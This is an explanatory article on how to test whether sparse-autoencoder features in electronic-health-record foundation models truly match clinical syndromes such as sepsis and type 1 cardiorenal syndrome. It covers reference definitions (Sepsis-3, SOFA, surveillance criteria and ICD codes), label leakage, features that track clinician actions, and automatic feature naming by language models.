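# Testing whether learned features in medical AI models match known clinical syndromes

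## What it means to say a model has learned a syndrome

An electronic health record (EHR) foundation model is a large neural network that learns from sequences of patient events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and drugs, without labels for any particular task. Such models can forecast deaths, readmissions and new diagnoses, but their internal representations are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to break those numbers down into features, recurring patterns that a person can name. Some of these features resemble syndromes, which are named sets of signs and findings that occur together, such as sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection) or cardiorenal syndrome (heart and kidneys failing together). It takes several different tests to determine whether a feature corresponds to the syndrome it resembles.

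*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is a good example of the claim that a model has learned a syndrome. It applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and each item is called a feature. The paper uses a language model to characterise these features. It reports that the health-record model encodes "candidate matches to known clinical syndromes", each as a single feature with a single meaning, and that these features are built up from simpler ones in earlier layers. It also reports that the model sorts illness differently from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code system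 that hospitals use largely for billing and statistics.

Two checks support the matches. To test external validity, the team compared feature activations with held-out ICD phenotypes and found that the two align. These phenotypes are conditions defined from diagnosis codes and set aside for the test. To test interventional consistency, the team used activation patching, which overwrites a number inside the model and records what changes further on. This produced measurable downstream effects in source-target pairs.

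These checks can support calling a feature a "candidate", but no more than that. Comparing features with ICD phenotypes is also in some tension with the paper's finding about how the model sorts illness. If the model's categories differ from ICD's, then ICD is an awkward standard for judging them, because a feature that tracked the real syndrome more closely than the billing codes do would score lower as a result.

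### From a patient record to a list of numbers

The first step in building such a model is to turn each record into something like a sentence. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes how this works for Comet, a model from the health-record vendor Epic. Its developers took 115 billion events from 118 million patients, put each patient's events in chronological order, and wrote each event as one or more tokens. Comet learns by predicting the next event, as a chatbot's model learns by predicting the next word. Given a patient's history, it can generate many possible futures. The share of those futures that include a readmission, for example, is the patient's estimated probability of readmission.

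In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied FlatASCEND, a smaller model with 14.5 million parameters and a vocabulary of 239 tokens for intensive-care data. Each event becomes a single composite token. For example, LAB:HBA1C:Q4 is a test of long-term blood sugar with a result in the fourth quintile, MED:METFORMIN is a diabetes drug, and DX:SEPSIS is a diagnosis of sepsis. The tokens leave out exact laboratory values and anything the doctor saw at the bedside that nobody coded.

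A model's input tokens limit what its features can represent. *SparseEHR*, another ICML 2026 model, was trained on diagnosis and procedure sequences from about 50 million people. A "sepsis feature" in such a model could only be a pattern of codes, because the input contains no blood pressures or white-cell counts. If the input includes the token DX:SEPSIS, a feature that detects only that token will match sepsis diagnoses closely, but this match would be poor evidence that the model has learned the syndrome.

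What a model learns also depends on where its records come from. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. It holds 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 ICU stays. The curators deliberately left the data uncleaned to reflect real practice, and they list the ICD diagnoses under hospital billing information. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which uses discharge summaries from the same hospital, warns that the codes for a visit often include entries that staff copied from earlier visits or added for billing. A model trained on MIMIC-IV therefore learns one hospital's recording and billing practices along with medicine, and its training does not separate the two.

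As the model reads the sequence, each layer computes a list of numbers at every position. This list, called the layer's activation, holds information the model has computed from that event and the ones before it. In FlatASCEND the list has 384 entries. Reading them one at a time doesn't help much. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain why for medical language models in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The information for a concept such as heart failure is spread over many entries, and each entry takes part in many concepts. This is called superposition, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo it.

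### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Write $h$ for the activation at one position. The version that Sainsbury and colleagues used, a TopK sparse autoencoder, does three things with it:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}},\; K)$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder (the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$) gives every feature in the dictionary a score for this activation. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{h}$, a reconstruction of the activation. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared distance between the activation and $\hat{h}$, and training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss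 small over many patients. FlatASCEND's dictionary has 3,072 features, eight times the length of the activation, and at most 16 can be active at any position.

TopK is one of several ways to keep the code sparse. The classical method, as Metzger and colleagues describe it, has no fixed $K$ and instead adds a penalty $\alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$ to the loss, which grows with the total strength of the features. Neither training objective contains clinical labels. People or language models name the features afterwards by looking at what makes each one fire.

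A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic and how something like a syndrome feature can arise. Suppose an activation has three entries, which stand for raised creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), raised BNP (a sign of a strained heart) and a diuretic prescription. One patient has $h = (3.1,\ 3.8,\ 2.0)$. The dictionary has five features, and $K = 2$. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the decoder's offset is zero.

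| Feature | Direction | Match with $h$ | Offset | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Creatinine raised | (1, 0, 0) | 3.1 | −3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2. BNP raised | (0, 1, 0) | 3.8 | −3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3. Diuretic given | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4. Creatinine and BNP raised together | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 5. Creatinine raised out of proportion to BNP | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

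The reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.94, 3.92, 2.0), and the loss is 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04.

Feature 4 looks like cardiorenal syndrome, but its advantage over separate features comes from the two-slot limit. With only two slots, a dictionary made of features 1, 2 and 3 would have to drop one of the three findings. Dropping the diuretic would add the least squared error, 2.0² = 4.0, whereas merging the two laboratory results adds only 0.04. With three slots, the merged feature would have no advantage, because features 1, 2 and 3 could reproduce $h$ exactly. Sparsity by itself therefore favors a combined feature wherever two findings occur together often enough, whatever the reason. They might occur together because of a disease process, or equally because the hospital orders both tests for the same kind of patient.

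FlatASCEND's features become more composite with depth. At the input layer, 45.7% of them fire on exactly one type of token. By layer 6 that share has fallen to 0.5%, and the average feature responds to about 30 token types. Syndromes would be sought in these deeper layers, but the dictionary is less faithful there. It reconstructs the input-layer activations almost perfectly, but on MIMIC-IV it recovers only 89.5% of the variance in the layer-6 activations. Some of the lost information matters for prediction. When Sainsbury and colleagues predicted hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of data, the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.914 and the SAE features 0.836, which is below the 0.864 achieved by simply counting tokens. AUROC is the probability that a random patient who died scores higher than a random patient who survived, and 0.5 is chance. If a search through the dictionary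 finds no sepsis feature, that is weak evidence that the model has no representation of sepsis, because the dictionary may have lost it.

### Why a syndrome is harder to match than a single finding

Some features are easy to check. Feature 31 in one of the FlatASCEND dictionaries fires on normal-range sodium, so a reader can check that label against the patient's sodium level. Feature 60 in another dictionary is nearly as simple, with 84% of its activity falling on the token for warfarin, a blood thinner.

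Feature 658 responds to 32 types of token, chiefly a high white-cell count, and captures how high counts occur together with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure). Sainsbury and colleagues call it "leukocytosis with antibiotic use", leukocytosis being a high white-cell count. This is a better name than "sepsis", which a hurried reader would choose, because it describes only what the tokens show. *INTERVenE* (2026), a study of short-range medical forecasting with a related kind of learned dictionary, similarly cautions that its clinical names come from the input tokens and not from an established interpretation of each feature.

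A syndrome combines several findings, so someone has to decide how many are enough, how abnormal each must be and how close together in time they must occur. This means no single entry in the record can show whether feature 658 should be called "sepsis". Groups also define syndromes differently. Public-health surveillance for respiratory or gastrointestinal syndromes usually relies on patients' complaints on arrival, while *EHRAdapt* (2026) follows earlier work in defining the same syndromes by sets of nonspecific ICD codes. A feature could therefore match only one of these definitions.

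The criteria for a syndrome can also change. An international panel redefined sepsis in 2016, partway through the period the MIMIC-IV database covers. To protect privacy, the database's curators shifted each patient's dates at random and left only a three-year range to indicate the true period. One of those ranges is 2014 to 2016, so researchers cannot tell which definition some patients' doctors were using.

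The signs and treatments of sepsis also occur without infection. White cells rise after surgery and on steroids, surgeons give antibiotics as a precaution, and a failing heart can require vasopressors. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, physicians asked to label a feature that fires on chest pain, the ST segment of the heart tracing and troponin (a marker of heart damage) might answer "myocardial infarction" or "unstable angina", and the feature alone doesn't show which is right. Treatment patterns can be mistaken for syndromes too. FlatASCEND's feature 696 fires on three classes of sedating drug and identifies patients on mechanical ventilators. Many of those patients have sepsis, but the feature reflects how the ICU sedates patients.

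### Four claims of rising strength

"The model has learned sepsis" can mean at least four things, and people easily confuse them. Suppose someone proposes feature 658 as a match for sepsis.

1. Correlation: the feature fires more strongly in patients with sepsis than in patients without it. Feature 658 would very likely pass. So, probably, would the sedation feature, along with anything else that tracks being gravely ill.
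2. Separation: the feature distinguishes sepsis from the conditions that resemble it. Here the comparison group is patients with a high white count for some other reason, or patients in shock from a failing heart. Beating a ward full of people with broken hips doesn't count for much.
3. Recurrence: the feature turns up again when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random starting point (a seed), and again in records from another hospital. This is a demanding standard at present. Across three seeds, Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21% of FlatASCEND's layer-6 features reappeared, and they advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.
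4. Use: the model relies on the feature when it makes predictions, so that suppressing it changes the forecasts in the direction medicine would lead one to expect. Sainsbury and colleagues tried this with features for slow blood clotting, and in none of four experiments did the effect fall clearly outside what randomly chosen features produced.

The order reflects how much a person must rule out before making each claim, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A model could rely heavily on a feature that does not distinguish sepsis from pneumonia, or contain a feature that separates them perfectly but does not affect any forecast.

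On this scale, the ICML paper's agreement with ICD phenotypes is evidence of correlation. Its patching results are relevant to use, but they show an effect on a later part of the model, not on a prediction about a patient. Testing separation requires comparisons with look-alike patients, and testing recurrence requires comparisons across new training runs and other hospitals.

### Who relies on the claim

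How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how the feature will be used. If a feature groups patients in a way that no existing diagnosis does, correlation is enough to justify a closer look, perhaps as a subtype of a known disease. Using the feature to define a study population requires stronger evidence. If the feature disappears when the model is retrained with a different random seed, other researchers cannot assemble the same group of patients, and the months spent characterising them are wasted.

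An auditor needs much more. The ICML paper gives auditing as its motive, since hospitals are considering these models for high-stakes use and predictive accuracy alone doesn't reveal what a model has learned. Such use is close. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* gave February 2026 as the date from which researchers at participating health systems could explore Comet in a virtual lab. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) lists differential diagnosis among the future uses of Curiosity, a family of models trained on more than 300 million patient records. An auditor who finds a "sepsis feature" in such a model may conclude that it recognises sepsis by its physiology and therefore approve it. That inference requires both use and separation. If the feature tracks antibiotic orders instead, the model will perform very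 well on old records, where treatment has already begun, and fail on the untreated patients for whom an early warning would matter most. With a vendor of Epic's size, the error would affect many hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* puts the company's share of the American acute-care records market at 43.7%.

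A clinician would see the feature as a line of explanation next to a risk score, such as "high risk, sepsis feature active". Metzger and colleagues imagine displays of roughly this kind, but they insist that sparse autoencoders are "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools" and cannot establish that a recommendation is correct. For example, a doctor might suspect an infection and order antibiotics. The order enters the record as a token, the feature activates on that token, and the screen shows signs of sepsis. This looks like a second opinion to the doctor, but her own order triggered it.

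## Fixing the definition of the syndrome before looking at features

Testing whether a feature matches a syndrome requires a rule for deciding which patients have the syndrome, called the reference standard. The tester should write this rule down before inspecting any features. Most syndromes have several published definitions that pick out different patients, so a tester who has already found a promising feature can usually find a definition that matches it.

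In FlatASCEND, the health-record model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied, feature 658 responds to a high white-cell count together with antibiotics. It would probably score well against the 1991 definition of sepsis, in which a high count is one of four qualifying signs. Feature 696 responds to the sedatives given to patients on ventilators, and would probably score well against the American surveillance definition, which counts the start of ventilation as organ failure. A feature that detects only the token DX:SEPSIS would score best against billing codes. A researcher could report any of these as "the sepsis feature" and cite a respectable definition in support.

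The 1991 definition is also very loose. It required an infection plus at least two signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing or an abnormal white count. Climbing a few flights of stairs can produce two of these signs. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* found that, among patients with suspected infection, 91.84% of those who died within 28 days met the SIRS criteria, but so did about 59% of those who survived. With a label this broad, features for fever, a fast pulse or being generally unwell could all be mistaken for sepsis features.

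### The Sepsis-3 criteria

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) gives the current international definition of sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". No clinical test measures a dysregulated response, so the paper also gives a working rule, which requires suspected or documented infection and an acute rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score.

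SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. These are the thresholds in the original version:

| System | 1 point | 2 points | 3 or 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: arterial oxygen pressure divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in (mm Hg) | below 400 | below 300 | below 200, with breathing support |
| Clotting: platelets (thousands per µL) | below 150 | below 100 | below 50 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0 or more |
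| Circulation | mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg | low-dose dopamine, or any dobutamine | higher-dose dopamine, or any adrenaline or noradrenaline |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 13–14 | 10–12 | below 10 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5 or more, or urine below 500 mL a day |

To apply the rule to a health record, a researcher first looks for suspected infection, meaning a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the culture came first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours; if the antibiotic came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. The researcher then checks whether SOFA rose by 2 points between 48 hours before the onset of suspected infection and 24 hours after it. Requiring a positive culture would miss most cases, because Singer and colleagues put culture-positive cases at only 30% to 40%.

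Two SOFA points can come from very different illnesses. A rise in creatinine from 1.0 to 2.1 adds two points, and so does a platelet count of 140 with a bilirubin of 1.5. Two patients can therefore both have sepsis without sharing an abnormal organ test. A feature that covered both of them would have to respond to something more general than any one organ, and the obvious candidates are suspicion of infection and severity of illness.

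### How much the details of the rule matter

Studies that all use Sepsis-3 can still disagree about which patients have sepsis, because its criteria can be calculated in different ways. *The Impact of Common Variations in Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score Calculation* (Alrawashdeh, Klompas and Rhee, 2024) applied the criteria in several ways to 1,064,459 hospitalisations in Massachusetts. The reference method found sepsis in 13.3% of them. Estimating lung function from oxygen saturation (SpO2), which a fingertip sensor can measure, instead of from arterial blood samples raised the figure to 18.3%. This change to one of the six organ scores added roughly 53,000 hospitalisations with sepsis.

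The choice of baseline made a similar difference. Sepsis-3 sets the baseline SOFA score at zero unless the patient has known organ disease, and many automated versions set it at zero for everyone. For sepsis that began outside the hospital, Alrawashdeh and colleagues found an incidence of 11.6% with a normal baseline and 6.9% when they took account of existing illnesses and earlier laboratory results. With a baseline of zero, a patient with chronic kidney disease whose creatinine is always 2.5 gains 2 points without getting any sicker, so any episode of cultures and antibiotics counts as sepsis. A feature for chronic kidney disease would then look partly like a sepsis feature. The researchers also compared methods for filling in missing values, and these agreed almost perfectly.

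An updated version of the organ score, SOFA-2, came out in October 2025. It allows SpO2 as a substitute for arterial samples, adjusts urine output for body weight and accounts for newer forms of breathing support. In *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied both versions to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection, including 48,460 from MIMIC-IV. The two versions agreed on 89.62% of patients. Another 6.84% met the criteria for sepsis only under SOFA-2, and 3.54% only under the original.

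That figure overstates how well the two versions agree on sepsis, because it includes the many patients whom neither labelled septic. Of the patients whom at least one version labelled septic, about 19% were labelled septic by only one. When both versions labelled a patient septic, they gave the same onset hour only 61.24% of the time. This difference in timing affects any test that reads a feature "before onset".

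SOFA-2 is a new way of scoring organ dysfunction and does not change the 2016 definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3). In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues still recommended that researchers calculate both SOFA and SOFA-2 until experts validate updated sepsis criteria. Children need a separate definition because Sepsis-3 covers adults. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine reports in *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) that the paediatric guidelines now use a new data-driven definition.

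### Surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has its own rule for counting sepsis across American hospitals, the Adult Sepsis Event. It requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, or fewer if the patient dies or leaves sooner. It also requires one sign of organ failure: starting vasopressors or mechanical ventilation, a raised lactate, or a marked change in creatinine, bilirubin or platelets. The four-day condition means nobody can apply the label on the first day, even to a patient who is already gravely ill.

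*The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* gives this definition a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 70%, so it misses three in ten true cases, and three in ten of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. An automated Swedish version of the Sepsis-3 rule did better, with a sensitivity of 89% and a PPV of 88%. The same review warns that the CDC's criteria for heart and lung failure depend on treatment, which biases the count towards patients eligible for aggressive care. A frail patient may be left out of the sepsis group only because the family declined a ventilator.

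Diagnosis codes disagree with the clinical criteria much more. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection* cites a study in which reviewers who read the medical records found sepsis in 4.1% of hospitalised patients, compared with 1.0% based on ICD-10 codes. Even if all those codes were correct, they would cover only about a quarter of the cases.

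*Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, a German review of 10,334 charts that used the older criteria for severe sepsis, helps explain the gap. Doctors had named sepsis in the chart in 88.9% of the cases that received the code, but in only 29% of those that did not. Coders mostly work from what doctors write, so the code partly records whether a doctor recognised sepsis and used the word.

Coding habits also drift over time. *Sepsis in silico* describes a period when American hospitals coded sepsis more often while codes for the usual underlying infections stayed level or fell, and suggests greater awareness and financial incentives as reasons. This drift can badly distort conclusions. According to The Hospitalist, *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) found that sepsis mortality fell by 7% a year using explicit codes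 but by 3.3% using clinical criteria.

ICD codes don't provide a single definition of sepsis either. Singer and colleagues recommended R65.20 as the primary ICD-10 code for sepsis. *Demographics and Infection Sources in Coding-Defined Sepsis at a Romanian County Emergency* instead included patients whose principal diagnosis was A40 or A41, which leaves out everyone with sepsis as a secondary diagnosis. It calls this group "coding-defined sepsis", and including the type of definition in the name is a good habit to copy.

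Phecodes merge related ICD codes into one condition for research. Testers who use them don't have to choose among near-duplicate codes, but they will still miss patients whose condition was never coded. Many phecode studies also count someone as a case only if the code appears on two separate dates. This rule is sensible for diabetes but fits sepsis poorly, because sepsis may begin and end within one hospital stay.

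### Cardiorenal syndrome and the order of events

With cardiorenal syndrome the difficulty is mainly one of sequence. The standard classification comes from a 2008 consensus conference of the Acute Dialysis Quality Initiative, an international group that develops guidance on kidney failure. It has five types:

| Type | What comes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, acute cardiorenal | The heart suddenly worsens, as in acute heart failure or cardiogenic shock | Acute kidney injury |
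| 2, chronic cardiorenal | Long-standing heart failure | Progressive chronic kidney disease |
| 3, acute renocardiac | The kidneys suddenly worsen | An acute heart problem, such as heart failure or a dangerous rhythm |
| 4, chronic renocardiac | Chronic kidney disease | Declining heart function, thickened heart muscle or cardiovascular events |
| 5, secondary | An illness of the whole body, such as sepsis or diabetes | Both heart and kidneys fail |

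Finding heart failure and kidney disease in the same record doesn't establish any of these. Both conditions are common in older patients, so many people have both by coincidence. If 20% of 10,000 patients have heart failure, 25% have kidney disease, and the two are unrelated, about 500 patients will have both. In real hospitals the number would be higher, because high blood pressure and diabetes damage both organs.

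Two patients can have the same findings but different types of cardiorenal syndrome. One has a heart attack on Monday, and her creatinine rises from 1.0 to 1.8 mg/dL by Wednesday, so she may have type 1. The other's kidneys fail on Monday, fluid builds up, and he has heart failure by Wednesday, so he may have type 3. A third patient has had heart failure for ten years and also has inherited kidney cysts, and his two diseases may be unrelated. A feature that responds to "heart trouble and kidney trouble" would activate for all three.

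For their mortality tests, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each feature over every position in a patient's sequence. That is reasonable for predicting death, but an average doesn't show whether the feature fired before or after the kidneys failed. BNP, the marker of heart strain in the earlier toy example, is also ambiguous. The kidneys help to clear it, so it can rise in kidney disease without heart failure. The toy dictionary's "creatinine and BNP raised together" feature could therefore be detecting kidney disease alone.

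ICD codes discard most of the information that separates the five types of cardiorenal syndrome. The American edition of ICD-10 has no code for any of them. Its index directs coders from cardiorenal syndrome to category I13, hypertensive heart and chronic kidney disease, which does not record which organ failed first. Acute kidney injury has a separate code, so type 1 usually appears as a heart-failure code and a kidney-injury code. A patient with stable heart failure and acute kidney injury from dehydration can have the same two codes. Discharge codes also do not record the hour of onset, so phecodes built from them cannot recover it.

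A usable reference standard for type 1 therefore needs dated measurements. The usual threshold for acute kidney injury is a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times baseline within seven days. The tester would require this rise to follow a documented decline in heart function, and would exclude patients with another likely cause, such as sepsis, dehydration or a drug that harms the kidneys. Even then, the order of events only suggests that the heart caused the kidney injury. Diuretics given for heart failure, for example, can also raise creatinine.

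### When the label is also an input

If the tester defines sepsis by ICD code, a feature for the token DX:SEPSIS will match the label almost perfectly because the label is also in the input, a problem called leakage.

Removing that one token may not be enough, because codes for septic shock or for blood infection with a named organism reveal nearly as much, and a sepsis code from an earlier admission can too. The tester has to delete all these tokens from the sequence and run the model again, not just ignore what the feature does at their positions. The model carries information forward from each event, so a feature may fire on a harmless potassium result because a sepsis code came ten events earlier.

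Late events leak in the same way. Sainsbury and colleagues point to comfort-care orders and withdrawal of treatment, which strongly indicate that a patient is dying. Their SAE features predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.997 when they covered the whole hospital stay, but only 0.836 when they covered the first 48 hours. The right cut-off depends on the setting. For outpatients, whose deaths came months or years later, the team used windows of up to a year.

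Switching from codes to Sepsis-3 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Creatinine and platelets are still in both the label and the input. That overlap is legitimate, since a real sepsis feature should respond to failing organs, but the overlap in cultures and antibiotics is harder to defend.

### When the feature tracks the clinicians

A health record mixes facts about the patient with facts about what the staff did. *Quantifying surprise in clinical care* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues in which some models received only demographics, admission details and the charges from the first day, which reflect what clinicians chose to do. These models performed competitively with models that received the full sequence of records. Doctors order tests and drugs because of what they see and suspect, so a model can rely on their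 judgement without representing the illness behind it.

In the Massachusetts data, a feature that fires exactly when a patient has had both a culture and antibiotics would fire in all 297,512 hospitalisations with suspected infection. These include all 141,052 with sepsis, because the Sepsis-3 rule requires both orders. The feature would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of about 83% and an AUROC of about 0.92, although it contains no information about any organ. If the tester compares only patients with suspected infection, the feature fires in everyone and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

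Feature 696, which Sainsbury and colleagues label an "ICU sedation pattern", responds most to benzodiazepines and also to opioids and propofol. They present it as evidence that deeper features encode treatment patterns and not just single drugs. Because so many septic patients are sedated, the feature would correlate with sepsis under almost any definition.

Sedation can even contribute to the sepsis label. A sedated patient responds poorly, which lowers the Glasgow Coma Scale score and can add up to 4 SOFA points if staff don't adjust for sedation. A patient who has just had heart surgery may be sedated, on a ventilator, and receiving low-dose noradrenaline and preventive antibiotics. If a doctor takes a culture because of a mild fever, this patient can meet Sepsis-3 without any infection. To find out what feature 696 tracks, a tester should compare it in sedated surgical patients without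 infection and in septic patients who are awake on an ordinary ward.

The decision to run a test is another clinical action. Alrawashdeh and colleagues found that 68.5% of patients lacked a bilirubin result on at least one day of the infection window, and their reference method treated missing values as normal. A patient whose worried doctor orders more tests therefore has more chances to score points. Some input formats let a tester separate the order from the result. Burkhart and colleagues write each laboratory result as two tokens, one for the type of test and one for its value, so a tester can change the value and leave the test in place. If a feature stays just as active when a high lactate is changed to a normal one, it is probably responding to the test having been done. FlatASCEND puts the test and its value into a single token, which makes this check harder.

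### The choices to record

The written definition should be specific enough for a stranger to select the same patients. The safest way to ensure this is to publish the definition as code, as *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* does for a Dutch intensive-care database. The table gives one defensible set of choices for each syndrome.

| Choice | Sepsis | Cardiorenal syndrome, type 1 |
|---|---|---|
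| Criteria | Sepsis-3 with original SOFA; baseline from earlier results where they exist; a repeat with SOFA-2 | Documented acute worsening of the heart, then acute kidney injury by creatinine; no other likely cause |
| Time window for the label | Organ scores from 48 hours before suspected infection to 24 hours after | Kidney injury within seven days after the heart worsens |
| Time window for the feature | Only events before the first culture or antibiotic | Only events before creatinine meets the threshold |
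| Excluded inputs | All diagnosis codes from the stay and earlier sepsis codes; in a stricter run, sedatives and vasopressors too | Heart and kidney diagnosis codes; in a stricter run, diuretics too |
| Comparison patients | Infection without organ failure; shock from a failing heart; major surgery, trauma or pancreatitis without infection | Acute heart failure with stable kidneys; kidney injury from dehydration; long-standing disease of both organs without a recent change |

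Ending the time window before the first culture removes the most obvious treatment signals, but some patients arrive already septic and receive antibiotics within minutes, which leaves almost no data for the model. The tester should decide in advance whether to drop these patients or analyse them separately. Stricter exclusions can also cause problems, because a model trained on complete records may behave oddly when half the drugs are missing. Running the analysis with and without the exclusions shows how much of the match depends on the excluded events.

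Comparison patients need their own written criteria, since "shock from a failing heart" is as open to interpretation as sepsis. Clinicians can disagree about individual cases of either, so the protocol should also name who decides disputed cases.

Sometimes a definition has to change because a database lacks the records it requires. Zhu and colleagues could not apply the culture rule throughout eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals, because only 22 of them had usable microbiology records. They used infection codes plus antibiotics instead, then tested this substitute in MIMIC-IV, where 88.2% of the sepsis cases it found also met the standard definition. A tester who plans to use a second database should check it for such gaps before fixing the rule. If the tester finds a gap after seeing the features, the report should give the date of the change and the results under both rules.

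## Finding and naming candidate matches

After fixing the syndrome's definition, the tester can search for matching features in two ways. The first is to start from a feature and work out what it means. This can turn up patterns that nobody thought to look for, but the result depends heavily on how the feature is named. The second is to start from the syndrome and look for the feature that fits it best. This avoids the naming problem, but some feature always scores highest, even if no feature in the dictionary represents the syndrome.

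### Naming a feature automatically

A dictionary can hold thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to name them. The full automatic labelling process has four steps.

1. Collect the records that activate the feature most strongly. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, took the 20 CT or MRI images that activated each feature most and kept the five that differed most from one another. This avoids near-duplicates, such as neighbouring slices of one scan. In health records, a single long hospital stay could fill the whole list, so each patient should get only one place on it.
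2. Add contrasting records, in which the feature stays silent. Near misses are the most useful. For a suspected sepsis feature, these could be patients with an infection but no organ failure.
3. Ask a language model for a name that covers the active records and leaves out the silent ones. The model shouldn't be able to copy the answer from the record. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, labelled the features of a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs). They showed the labeller the heart tracings but withheld the text of the machine-written reports. With health records, the tester would hide the diagnosis tokens.
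4. Test the name on unseen records. Duan and colleagues gave a language model only the description, had it predict how strongly the feature would fire on new recordings, and compared the predicted ranking with the real one.

Contrasting and unseen records are very important for syndromes, because a feature's strongest examples often fit several names equally well. Suppose a feature responds to a high white-cell count together with antibiotics, as FlatASCEND's feature 658 does. The table tests two possible names for such a feature on six invented patients.

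| Patient | Does the feature fire? | Prediction from "sepsis" | Prediction from "high white count with antibiotics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with organ failure, high white count, antibiotics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urinary infection with organ failure, high white count, antibiotics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appendix removed, high white count, preventive antibiotics, organs healthy | Yes | No | Yes |
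| Sepsis with a low white count, antibiotics | No | Yes | No |
| High white count from steroids, no antibiotics | No | No | No |
| Shock from a failing heart, normal white count | No | No | No |

Both names are correct for the first two patients, who would probably top the list of activating records. "Sepsis" is correct for four of the six patients, and the plainer name is correct for all six.

Research teams also filter the dictionary before labelling it. Duan and colleagues dropped features that never fired, fired rarely, fired weakly or fired almost constantly. Wesp and colleagues labelled only the 250 features per model with the highest consistency scores, which are higher when a feature's top images show the same organs. That makes sense for anatomy, but a similar filter could remove features that match syndromes. The deep features that Sainsbury and colleagues found in FlatASCEND span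 several clinical categories, so they would score low on a similar measure. Dropping features that rarely fire could also remove those that match rare syndromes.

### Tying the labels to diagnosis codes

A language model that labels features can invent a plausible diagnosis code. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, prevented this in CAST, their system for models that read hospital discharge notes. For each feature, the labeller received the ten words or word fragments that activated it most, with the surrounding text. It wrote a short description and five medical search terms. A search of the ICD-10 database then returned candidate codes, and the labeller could choose only from those.

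Across twelve combinations of model, layer and autoencoder type, the labeller attached at least one code to between 48.1% and 57.7% of the features. The features without a code are not necessarily failures, since many features detect things like line breaks or the placeholders that replace patients' names in clinical text.

Limiting the choice to retrieved codes guarantees that a code exists, but not that it describes the feature. Several of the features that Mu and Chen list as most influential have codes that contradict their descriptions:

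| What activates the feature | Labeller's description | Meaning of an assigned code |
|---|---|---|
| A soft, normal abdomen on examination | Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | Abnormal bowel sounds (R19.1) |
| A note that the patient walks independently | Independent walking | Immobility syndrome (M62.3) |
| A note that attention is "grossly intact" | The word "intact" applied to bodily functions | Altered mental status (R41.82) |
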